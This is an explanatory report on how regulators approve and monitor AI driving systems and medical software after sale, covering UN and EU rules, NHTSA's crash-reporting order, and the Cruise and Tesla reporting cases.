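# Independent checks on manufacturers' monitoring of AI systems in service, and reliable reporting to the authorities that approved them

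## How approval, monitoring and reporting fit together

A company needs a public authority's permission to sell certain dangerous products, including many medical devices and, in Europe, cars. Some of these products now contain artificial intelligence, such as a driving system that steers and brakes with nobody at the wheel, or software that looks for tumours in a scan. The public body that gives permission, the approving authority, examines the system before it goes on sale. After that, the manufacturer (the company that holds the approval) does most of the monitoring. It collects data on how the system performs in use, which is called in-service monitoring, and sends the authority reports based on those data. The authority can restrict or withdraw its permission, but it can hardly do so over a problem it doesn't know about. These rules are most developed for automated driving.

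### Type approval and self-certification

In Europe the permission is a type approval. An authority examines a design and, if it meets the rules, issues a certificate that covers every vehicle built to that design. Each member state has its own approval authority. The European Union sets the common procedure in Regulation 2018/858, which also incorporates UN vehicle regulations, either as requirements or as alternatives to the Union's own rules. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the authority or a testing body working for it assesses the driving system of a fully automated vehicle against EU specifications. Since 2022 EU law has allowed a manufacturer to register at most 1,500 vehicles of one driverless type a year across the Union. The Commission has begun to lift that limit only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself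 at no more than 30 km/h.

The United States relies on self-certification by manufacturers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes binding safety standards, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets them, and NHTSA acts afterwards if the vehicle turns out not to. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule covered automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's survey. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, and in 2026 it asked to reinstate a reduced version of its incident reporting for automated driving. Much of the rest falls to the states. The law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that a bill in Congress would replace the states' separate rules with a federal framework. Under self-certification, an American driverless car has no federal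 certificate describing its driving system as examined by an authority, so there is no official baseline against which to compare later versions.

Britain is building a system with more stages. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, type approval comes first. The government must then authorise the vehicle, once satisfied that the vehicle can drive safely and legally without a driver. When the vehicle is on the road, a regulator with powers to monitor safety data and enforce compliance takes over. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) also lists an independent investigation function.

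### When the product is software that learned from data

Type approval suits a headlamp or a brake because later units are much like the one the authority tested and age in ways engineers understand. It suits a driving system that learned from data less well, because engineers train the model on recorded driving and nobody writes down the rule by which it gives way to a cyclist. The most extreme version is "end-to-end" driving, in which a single AI model does the whole job from perception to decision. Japan submitted a paper on it to a UN working group in October 2026. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that indexes the UN's vehicle documents, Japan saw advantages, including less dependence on detailed maps, but was concerned that outsiders can see little of how the model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause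 of an accident.

Machine-learned software does not have to keep learning while it drives. A manufacturer can train a version, test it, freeze it and only then install it. GlobalAutoRegs records a discussion in which an expert from the International Telecommunication Union called this sequence good practice. But the manufacturer can then train another version and send it over the air to every vehicle it has sold, replacing the software that drives the vehicle while the hardware stays the same.

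Proposals differ on what should happen to the approval at that point. The UN's vehicle forum, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), recommended in 2024 that updates to AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions without a return to certification (UNECE, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, 2024). Which updates would need recertification depends heavily on how "significantly" is interpreted. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed instead to regulate how the manufacturer handles its data, training, testing and changes, so that each model update would not need re-approval. There is a fair case for this, since an update may well repair a fault, and waiting for re-approval would keep the fault on the road. But the authority would no longer learn of a change by being asked to approve it.

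Vehicles also change without new software, as sensors wear and people use the cars in new ways. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an article on an EU-funded project to build such monitoring, describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". It adds that periodic roadworthiness inspections were never meant for systems this complex.

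### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving that share a technical core but differ in legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty among countries that use type approval, including the EU states, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and each accepts the others' approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can decide how to use. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says a country is expected to start a process to adopt some or all of the text, or explain in writing why it cannot. Sidley's lawyers thought the United States would "almost certainly" not write it into law.

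Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the treaty's members on 30 July gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that it would take effect sooner, in about a month. The guidance on applying it is still a draft, which the forum may adopt in March.

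Both texts differ from most vehicle rules. Japan's representative, presenting the drafts in March 2026, explained that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria, according to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety management system is a manufacturer's set of documented processes for finding, judging and reducing risk throughout a product's life. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. It might include a claim that the car copes with children who step out between parked vehicles, an argument that the chosen tests cover that danger, and results from simulation, test track and public road.

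Track tests alone cannot show that an automated driving system is safe. A brake can be tested by measuring whether the car stops within a set distance, but no comparable list of tests covers driving. A system that passes two hundred set situations may fail in the next one, and a manufacturer that knows the two hundred in advance can tune its software to them. The UN rules require a safety level at least that of a "competent and careful human driver", which a few hours at a test track cannot measure. The European Union gives a similar reason in its rules for fully automated vehicles, where the complexity of the systems makes it necessary to add manufacturer documentation and a safety management system to the tests. Tests remain part of approval. For valet parking, the EU rules list the scenarios, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

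An authority that reads a safety case is judging an argument whose evidence comes largely from the manufacturer, and part of that argument is a forecast. The simulations rely on assumptions about how often pedestrians step out and how other drivers behave. Those assumptions may be wrong, which can only be discovered on real roads. Under these rules, in-service monitoring therefore supplies the evidence that the original approval had to do without. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, makes much the same point. It welcomes the rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

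### From the road to the authority in six steps

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022), written for the British government, sets out how monitoring could work in practice. They designed the scheme with slow driverless shuttles in mind but intended it to extend to other vehicles. Its in-service part can be summarised in six steps, illustrated here with an imaginary event. On a wet evening, an automated car turns into a side street and brushes a cyclist, who falls and bruises a wrist.

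1. The event happens. At this point only the cyclist and perhaps a passer-by know of it.
2. The system detects it. A hard crash is easy to notice, but a handlebar scraping along a door may jolt the car less than a pothole does. Perren and colleagues wanted additional ways of finding events for this reason, since a vehicle's own triggers have limits.
3. The vehicle stores a raw record, meaning the data as they stood before anyone selected or summarised them. The UN rules require a dedicated data storage system for this, with protection against tampering.
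4. The manufacturer investigates and classifies. Was there a collision at all? Does a bruised wrist count as an injury? Was the system driving, or had a person just taken over?
5. The manufacturer sends a report. Perren and colleagues would have it report a collision with injury at once, along with any event showing that the safety case no longer holds, and put everything else into periodic reports. The UN rules have their own triggers and deadlines.
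6. The authority acts. It can ask for more, order a remedy or impose a sanction. Perren and colleagues reserved criminal prosecution for companies that mislead the regulator, for instance by withholding data. If the car met every requirement and was still unsafe, they would have the authority review the requirements.

Mistakes at some steps are harder to correct than mistakes at others. If the manufacturer wrongly files the cyclist's fall as a scrape with a kerb, someone can correct that later, provided the raw record survives. If the car never detected the contact, there may be no record to reopen, and the authority can learn of the fall only through the cyclist or the police. The manufacturer also runs every step between the event and the report to the authority. Even interpreting the raw record takes the manufacturer's help, since under the draft rules, as Sidley describes them, the stored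 data come in standard formats with interpretive information from the manufacturer.

### What a check has to establish

Anyone who wants to verify such reports needs to check whether they include all the events, whether they describe each one correctly, and whether the system in the field still has the exact software, hardware and settings that the approval covers.

Suppose that a manufacturer has 20,000 approved vehicles of one type, which together drive 300 million kilometres a year, or 15,000 kilometres each. For that year it reports 60 reportable crashes, meaning those the rules oblige it to report, which is a rate of 0.20 per million kilometres, or one for every five million. No such fleet or manufacturer exists, and under the EU's present limit of 1,500 registrations a year, putting that many vehicles of one type on the road would take more than thirteen years.

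Suppose the vehicles failed to detect 15 more crashes like the cyclist's. The true number is then 75 and the true rate 0.25 per million kilometres, so the manufacturer has reported 80 per cent of the crashes it should have, even if nobody lied. Describing the kilometres wrongly can distort the rate as much, even when every crash is reported. If people drove 60 million of the 300 million kilometres themselves, and all 60 crashes happened under automation, those crashes belong to 240 million kilometres and the rate is again 0.25.

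Suppose the count and the distance are both right, but the manufacturer sent out new driving software at the end of June. The fleet had 20 crashes over 150 million kilometres before the update and 40 over the same distance after it. The annual figure of 0.20 crashes per million kilometres is correct, but the rate rose from about 0.13 before the update to about 0.27 after it. An authority that does not know the date of the update has no reason to split the year there. It needs to know which version was running before it can ask whether the rise is more than chance and whether the software caused it.

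An auditor can check the manufacturer's monitoring process or the data it produces, and the two checks are easily confused. Checking the process means finding out whether the manufacturer has a rule for what counts as a contact, trained people to review the recordings, and a way for bad news to reach someone with authority. Perren and colleagues recommended such an audit of the safety management system before approval and at intervals afterwards, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists audited safety management systems among the requirements of the new UN rules. An auditor can check the data by reclassifying a sample of raw records, or by looking for crashes known from other sources that should be among the 60.

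In the invented fleet, the manufacturer could pass the process audit with its 15 crashes still missing. The procedure exists and the staff follow it, but someone set the threshold for a contact too high. A check of the data could reveal the missing crashes, but finding the threshold that excluded them would probably also require examining the process. A clean data check this year is weak grounds for trusting next year's report if the process behind the reports is poor.

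## Why a manufacturer's own reports are not enough

The hypothetical manufacturer left 15 crashes out of its report because it did not know about them. A manufacturer may also have reasons not to report a crash it knows about.

### When hiding an event pays

G is the amount a manufacturer gains by hiding an event from the authority, such as the cost of an avoided recall or the profit from a second city that the authority would otherwise have closed to it. The authority finds out anyway with probability q, and the manufacturer then loses F through fines, suspended permits and departing customers. Hiding the event costs qF on average, so it is profitable whenever G is greater than qF.

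Suppose a manufacturer gains $5 million by hiding a problem and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and paying a $20 million penalty. Hiding the problem then costs $2 million on average and leaves the manufacturer $3 million ahead. If lawmakers double the penalty, the expected cost rises to $4 million, which is still less than the gain. They would have to raise the penalty above $50 million to make hiding the problem a losing bet.

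The penalty could stay at $20 million while an independent verifier draws one in five of the manufacturer's raw records at random and compares them with its reports. A hidden event would then stay hidden only if it did not come to light in the old ways (a 90 per cent chance) and the sample missed it (80 per cent), which happens 72 per cent of the time. So q rises to 28 per cent, the expected cost of hiding the event is $5.6 million, and hiding it no longer pays. This assumes that the manufacturer cannot keep the record of the event out of the sample.

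Tripling the chance of discovery, q, raises the expected fine as much as tripling the fine itself, F. Raising q is more practical, because legislators cap fines and a company cannot pay more than it owns. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to the carmaker Tesla, US law allows at most about $139 million for a related series of daily violations. With a 1 per cent chance of discovery, the expected fine is then only about $1.4 million. A verifier who samples raw records will also find crashes that somebody misfiled by mistake, and heavier fines do little to prevent such mistakes.

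Few companies will do this calculation. The people who decide what goes into a report are usually busy with other work, and what they leave out may depend more on what worries them at the time than on any estimate of q. A well-documented case from San Francisco looks much like this, although it ended in a criminal charge.

### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman at a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car's software did not detect that she was underneath, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The car then started moving again to pull over and dragged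 her more than 20 feet (six metres).

Much of what outsiders know about the next day comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which worked for Cruise and General Motors. Cruise (2024) filed the report with a state regulator. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. They found that more than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October, including some of those who gave the briefing. The car's cameras had recorded the dragging in a 45-second video.

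The company's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that had blamed the Cruise car for the first impact, and they spent the night trying to get the Nissan mentioned. They also had a good deal to lose, because the director of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was due at their offices that day to discuss expanding the fleet in San Francisco.

Cruise briefed NHTSA by video call in the morning. In a preparatory meeting, a senior company lawyer had called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it. They planned to play the whole video and wait for questions. The connection kept failing, the regulators did not see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise brought it up. Early that afternoon Cruise sent NHTSA the video file. About an hour later it filed the written report that NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order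 required within a day. The form calls for an account of what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's narrative ended at the car's first stop.

A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted Cruise's initial report to NHTSA. Company policy required two people to approve the draft. They were the lawyer who had named the dragging as the biggest issue and the person who ran communications, but no one discussed adding it to the report. For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news of the incident or the injured woman. One replied that there was none, meaning only that there was no news of her medical condition, and Cruise told NHTSA that it had no updates. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement that followed, the first report to describe the dragging arrived on 3 November, a month after the crash.

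Two California agencies had a say in whether Cruise could carry passengers. One of them, the DMV, issues permits for driverless vehicles. Its officials said Cruise had shown them only part of the video on 3 October. All but one of the Cruise employees present said they had played all of it, and a forensic examination of the computer was inconclusive. Whether or not they played the full video, Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging, which the DMV said it learned about from another agency.

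The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) states that a Cruise employee told the commission by phone that the car had stopped immediately, but left out the rest of what happened. The commission, which licenses passenger services, received the video on 19 October, after a formal request. Cruise then published a blog post saying that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, which the commission called misleading. The employee remembered offering the video during the call, but the analyst who took the call swore that the employee had not. The analyst's colleague, Dilgassa (2023), also swore to having received no unprompted offer.

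People outside the company discovered the omission because they saw the raw record. On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise played the video, this time without a fault, to San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials. After one viewing, a fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Cruise replayed the video as many as half a dozen times. NHTSA's staff also found the dragging when they watched the file, and one of them raised it with Cruise on 13 October, according to employees' accounts in the report that Cruise filed. Reporting therefore failed at step five of the path from the road to the authority. The car had stored the event and the company's staff had understood it, but the written report left it out.

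The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because of how the car had behaved and partly because of what Cruise had left out. The utilities commission settled with Cruise in June 2024 for $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days of withholding, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. Local News Matters reported that when the judge asked why Cruise should pay less than the maximum, its president raised the offer on the spot, which suggests that the sum mattered little to the company. The commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation, SFist (2024) reported.

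The federal penalties were larger. In September 2024 Cruise settled with NHTSA, agreeing to pay $1.5 million and to produce a plan to improve its reporting. For at least two years it also had to send regular reports on distance driven, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. In November it admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 and run a compliance programme. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California can revive the prosecution if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years.

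The three payments come to about $2.1 million. SFist put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million. According to Fortune (2024), General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of Cruise's nearly 4,000 employees. Most of F therefore came from losses other than the fines. It is hard to say how much of F resulted from the company's silence, because a driverless car dragging a pedestrian would probably have led to an investigation and a recall even if the company had been candid.

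It is also hard to say how deliberate the silence was. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement. Ten months later the company, which had paid for their report, accepted a criminal charge that included intent. That admission makes the lawyers' finding look generous, although it was negotiated with prosecutors and not proved at trial. Luu, an engineer who summarised the report, thought such conduct was normal in technology companies and probably more open than at most of them. If that is right, it should worry an authority that depends on reports from such companies. The California Public Utilities Commission did not have to decide whether the silence was deliberate, because under its rules a company can mislead by leaving out an essential fact, whatever it intended.

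### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with the same crash-reporting order (NHTSA, *Opening Resume*, 2025). The crashes involved driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but a person has to supervise it. Numerous reports had reached the agency several months or more after the crash, although the order required most of them within one or five days of the company receiving notice. Tesla had sent many of these reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It blamed a problem in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025).

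NHTSA's letter to Tesla that September listed 123 reports with potentially worrying delays. The agency asked about breakdowns in the software that searches Tesla's databases, interruptions in the flow of data from the cars, and communication modules in the cars that had not worked as designed, any of which could delay a report. Tesla had said it learned of some of the crashes through an "Internal Data Process Review", which suggests that its staff found them while reviewing data the company already held. If so, the delay arose between steps three and four, after the car had stored a record but before anyone looked at it.

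The deadline starts when the manufacturer receives notice of a crash, not when the crash happens. NHTSA therefore asked for the date of notice in each case, and without those dates nobody can tell how many of the 123 reports were late. A manufacturer whose data link is down may not receive notice, so the deadline may not start until the link is working again. Until then the company is spared the work of reporting, even if it hides nothing, and it has little reason to repair the link quickly.

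On 10 October 2025 NHTSA reissued the letter as a second *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) and moved the deadline from 6 to 21 November. It dropped its September demand for a list of every reportable crash that Tesla knew of from customers' claims but had not reported. NHTSA now asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own vehicle data do not support. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a particular crash that killed four people. Tesla blamed that crash on a drunk driver, according to the headline of a news article that NHTSA cited. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had finished reviewing its older data and whether it thought reporting from any source might still be incomplete. NHTSA did not find in either letter that Tesla had broken the rules.

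NHTSA could spot these delays by comparing the date of each crash with the date Tesla reported it. That method cannot find crashes Tesla never reported, so the agency had to look for those in other sources, such as customers' claims and the newspaper.

### Four ways for a report to fail

NHTSA did not get facts it wanted in either the Cruise or the Tesla case, but fixing the problem in one case would have done little to fix it in the other. The table illustrates the four main kinds of failure using the imaginary cyclist who falls after an automated car brushes past.

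| Kind of failure | How the fall goes unreported | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Staff watch the recording and leave the fall out of the report | A verifier with access to the raw record, and penalties |
| Failure to detect | The car never registers the contact | More sensitive triggers, and records from police and hospitals |
| Slow processing | The recording sits in a database for eight months | Deadlines, and regular tests that a recorded event reaches the people who review it |
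| Honest misclassification | A reviewer takes the contact for a scrape with the kerb | Clearer definitions, and a second reviewer for a sample of recordings |

All four look the same to the authority at first, because in each case the cyclist's fall is missing from the report. The difference matters for penalties. Heavy fines are a sensible response to deliberate concealment, and large manufacturers do sometimes conceal things, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on diesel emissions tests. But if an authority fines a company just as heavily for every old crash the company finds in its own archive, the company has a reason to stop looking. Authorities should want manufacturers to review their older data, as Tesla did, whatever prompted the review.

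A single case can also involve several kinds of failure. Cruise's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, which is why the car moved again. The paralegal who wrote the report did not know the facts, and others who did kept quiet. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports to NHTSA, it amended four more, all on low-speed crashes without severe injury, to add details about what its driving system had done. The omissions may have reflected honest differences over how much to write. NHTSA's remedy included procedures and training as well as a financial penalty, which seems right for a failure with several causes.

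Undetected failures are likely to be a bigger problem for some medical software than for cars. People usually notice a car crash immediately, but if software overlooks a tumour in a scan, nobody notices until a doctor finds it months later, perhaps at another hospital. Somebody then has to go back to the old scan, find out whether the software or the radiologist missed the tumour, and tell the manufacturer. If nobody does, the manufacturer can report every event it knows of, on time and in good faith, and the authority will still have a poor idea of how often the software fails. Fining the manufacturer or inspecting its files would not help much, but comparing old scans with later diagnoses might.

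### Why the manufacturer should still do the monitoring

There are still good reasons for the manufacturer, rather than the authority, to monitor the systems. The manufacturer already has the sensors and the data, and its engineers know what the logs mean and are the ones who can repair faults. Within about a month of the San Francisco crash, Cruise had written a software update that, it told NHTSA, would have kept the car where it was.

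An authority that duplicated a manufacturer's monitoring would spend a lot of money to catch few events. According to the report Cruise filed, the crash was the first in which one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. An authority with its own cameras and analysts would have had to follow the fleet for all those miles to catch that one crash, and would then have needed Cruise's engineers to explain why the car pulled over.

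These are arguments against a second monitoring system, but checking the first one takes much less work. In the Cruise case, it meant watching a 45-second video and comparing it with a paragraph of text. If the invented manufacturer attached a recording of that length to each of its 60 crash reports, one person could watch them all in 45 minutes, though judging them would take longer. The checker only compares each report with the data behind it, so the manufacturer's sensors, staff and procedures stay in place.

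Even when a regulator has the data, someone must be responsible for comparing it with the manufacturer's report and have the power to require a correction. NHTSA received the video before the written report on 3 October, but Cruise did not correct its account until a month later, after a permit had been suspended.

The authority needs outside sources to learn about crashes missing from the manufacturer's data. NHTSA cited four incidents when it opened its investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media.

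## What manufacturers must report, and how soon

Cruise may not have had to report the two incidents that NHTSA found only on social media, because the American order covers crashes, not cases where a car drives too close to a pedestrian without touching anyone.

Every reporting rule sets a threshold like this, and lawmakers have set it differently for cars, medical devices and AI models. The rules also differ on when the deadline starts, who receives the report and whether anyone else has to check it. The imaginary cyclist who fell and bruised a wrist is a useful test case because such a slight injury could fall above or below the threshold.

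### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

Regulation 185 is still in its six-month objection period and binds nobody before the end of January 2027. The UN Secretary-General received the text on 28 July 2026, and the UN notice to the treaty's members is dated 30 July. Under the treaty terms quoted in the notice, the regulation will not apply in a country that objects, and a country that accepts it may still decline to start applying it on the day it takes effect.

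Global Technical Regulation No. 26 creates reporting duties only in countries that adopt it, as China is preparing to do. According to UNECE's record of a January 2026 session, China's delegate described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

Both texts tie reporting to the manufacturer's safety management system. According to Sidley, the draft requires manufacturers to have processes to monitor the driving system, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use the lessons to revise their list of hazards. Annex 3 of the UN Regulation and Annex 1 of the Global Technical Regulation explain what is reportable, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two grades of occurrence, critical and significant.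 Reports are either short-term or periodic, and the accompanying guidance has a template for each.

Even collisions need a reporting threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs, by April 2026 the drafters of the guidance had settled how the trigger of a car's crash recorder relates to a critical occurrence. They were still working on examples of a car driving outside the conditions it was designed for. If the recorder's trigger were the only test, the cyclist's fall would probably not count as critical, because the contact was so light.

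A failed stop is harder to define. When an automated car cannot continue, perhaps because a sensor has failed, it has to reach what the rules call a mitigated risk condition, such as standing on the shoulder or in a parking space. In July 2026 the drafters revised their example of a failure to do this, which now describes a car that does not reach a safe state in the way set out in its manufacturer's safety case (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). They removed passages about the stopping place the car selects, and postponed the question of stopping places that contribute to a collision.

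The manufacturer's safety case therefore helps determine what it has to report. A car that stops just past a blind bend, exactly as its safety case describes, has not failed by the standard in that example. If another driver then hits it, the collision may be reportable, but a hundred such stops without a collision may not be. Britain was still asking in September what manufacturers should record and report after a stop of this kind.

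Warning signs like these could also reach the authority through safety performance indicators, ongoing measures of how safely a system drives. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on two of them, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision. The researchers tested both on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of human drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means the measure rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 times in 100. Distance seems to perform well enough to justify reporting it, but crashes are so rare that an alarm based on it could still go off far more often in ordinary driving than before a crash.

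It can also be unclear which company has to report. A carmaker may buy its driving system from a software firm, and Britain has examined whether an authority could approve such a system separately from the car. The British paper lists advantages, including fewer repeated assessments, but warns that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility might be unclear. If the software firm holds the recording of the cyclist's fall and the carmaker receives the cyclist's complaint, each has only part of the information needed for the report.

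### Guidance, gaps and proposed amendments

The guidance document will explain the two UN texts "without introducing new obligations", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It went to the UN forum for discussion in November 2026 and may come to a vote in March 2027, when Regulation 185 could already have been in force for several weeks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that some governments wanted the document early, while others feared that changing the timetable would put their national processes at risk.

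The drafters considered softer wording for several passages on safety management. A proposal in July replaced a sentence about ensuring that communication channels are effective with one about whether channels exist. Another dropped the expectation that manufacturers actively develop their staff's competence and focused instead on whether they have and maintain training plans. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to replace "ensures" with "focuses on" in the passage on tracking safety outcomes over time.

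These edits may have been made because guidance that cannot create duties needs careful wording. Still, an auditor learns more by checking whether people report problems through a communication channel than by confirming that the channel exists. Cruise required two people to approve its report to NHTSA, but the report still omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

Britain has found that some requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation 185 have no specific assessment in section 8, which covers how to assess them, and that some assessments in section 8 have no corresponding requirement. Britain asks in its paper whether to keep section 8 as it is, align it with the requirements, simplify it, merge it into other sections or remove it. A manufacturer must still meet a requirement that has no assessment, but the authority has no instructions for checking it, so two authorities could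 reasonably handle it differently.

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to the provisions on safety management and in-service reporting in both UN texts and the guidance. GlobalAutoRegs also files the proposal under the UN rules on crash recorders and software updates. This may mean the Commission wants to link reports more closely to recorded data and software versions, though the filing is weak evidence for that. The group responsible for the next phase first meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists intermediate drafts as expected in January 2028 and final drafts as due by January 2029.

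Not every authority has to be able to judge a safety case. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to those that only accept another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to authorities that grant approvals, according to UNECE. A country could therefore have thousands of automated cars on its roads and depend on a foreign authority to understand the reports about them.

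### The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles

EU Regulation 2022/1426 already sets definite reporting deadlines. One of its purposes is to specify which data from vehicles in use a manufacturer must report. According to a UK government memorandum, the reporting covers both critical and non-critical incidents.

A critical occurrence is a collision with the driving system engaged in which someone needs medical attention, an airbag goes off or the damage exceeds a threshold. The manufacturer must notify the approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities and the Commission of any critical occurrence without delay. It has one month to report certain other problems that it needs to remedy, such as the system driving outside the approved conditions or failing to reach a safe stop. Each year it also sends the authority that approved the system a report on the listed occurrences, with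 evidence that the system is performing as safely as the pre-sale assessment suggested.

The fall is a critical occurrence if the cyclist sees a doctor about the wrist. Otherwise, it is more likely to be a minor incident for the annual report, provided the manufacturer knows about it. The threshold depends on what happened to the cyclist, even though the car behaved the same way in both cases and an authority interested in that behaviour would want to see both events.

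For now, there should be few urgent reports. A manufacturer may register up to 1,500 vehicles of one type in a year. If each travels 15,000 kilometres a year, together they would cover 22.5 million kilometres. At the invented fleet's rate of 0.20 crashes per million kilometres, they would have four or five reportable crashes a year, few enough that an authority could examine the raw record of every one.

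*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) focuses mainly on checking the manufacturer's process. It combines an assessment of the driving system's safety concept with an audit of the safety management system, and has a section on the competence of the auditors and assessors.

### Driver assistance under UN Regulation No. 171

Regulation 171 covers driver assistance. Under the European Union's published text, drivers "always remain responsible" for controlling the vehicle and must constantly watch the road and the system.

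The manufacturer must notify the approval authority of a safety-critical occurrence without unnecessary delay. The notice can start with basic facts, such as the time and place. The manufacturer then investigates whether the assistance system caused the occurrence and tells the authority what it found. The manufacturer also reports at least once a year on how the system is used and how safely it operates.

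The manufacturer's finding on cause deserves the closest scrutiny. Because the driver has to supervise at all times, nearly every crash can be explained by saying that the driver should have braked. A manufacturer could blame the driver each time with some justification and miss a pattern in the system's behavior, such as often failing to slow for stopped vehicles at night. An authority would need the individual cases to notice this pattern, because the manufacturer would have attributed every crash to the driver.

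In September 2026 the UN working party adopted amendments that align Regulation 171's continued-compliance provisions with those for automated lane-keeping systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The American crash-reporting order

NHTSA's order requires the companies it names to report a qualifying crash on a public road if the driving or assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, regardless of cause or fault. Under the terms that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a serious crash within five days of receiving notice of it. A crash is serious if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, so the cyclist's fall would qualify even without the bruise.

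For automated driving, the company must list less serious crashes in a monthly report if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. It does not have to report such crashes monthly for driver assistance.

Those requirements are less strict than the ones that applied to Cruise in 2023. In 2025 NHTSA replaced the one-day report and ten-day update with a single report due within five days. It also introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring reports on driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away. In 2026 NHTSA asked to reinstate the reporting in reduced form.

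The five-day deadline has some merit. A report written after five days can be more complete than one written overnight, and Cruise's ten-day update did not correct its first account. But the update gave companies a fixed date to review their reports, and an authority might have made better use of that date than Cruise did.

Even with a five-day deadline, a report can come long after the crash, because the deadline runs from the day the manufacturer receives notice. Suppose the cyclist falls on 1 March, the car does not detect the contact, and a letter from the cyclist's lawyer reaches the manufacturer on 20 May. The report is then due on 25 May, 85 days after the fall, and a manufacturer that files it that day has complied in full. NHTSA's definition of notice includes complaints, lawsuits and news stories, so a manufacturer cannot ignore the letter merely because its own data contain no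 record of the contact.

On the report form, companies give details of the crash and the vehicle, the software version and a written account. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the account and the software version as confidential business information. The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drove, so outsiders need distance figures from another source to calculate a crash rate. It also does not require anyone independent to check a report before or after the company sends it.

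### Medical devices

Medical device law in both the United States and the EU makes the duty to report depend on a possible causal link between the device and harm. In the United States, a manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when information reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. The manufacturer usually has 30 calendar days to report after becoming aware of the event, but only five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports.

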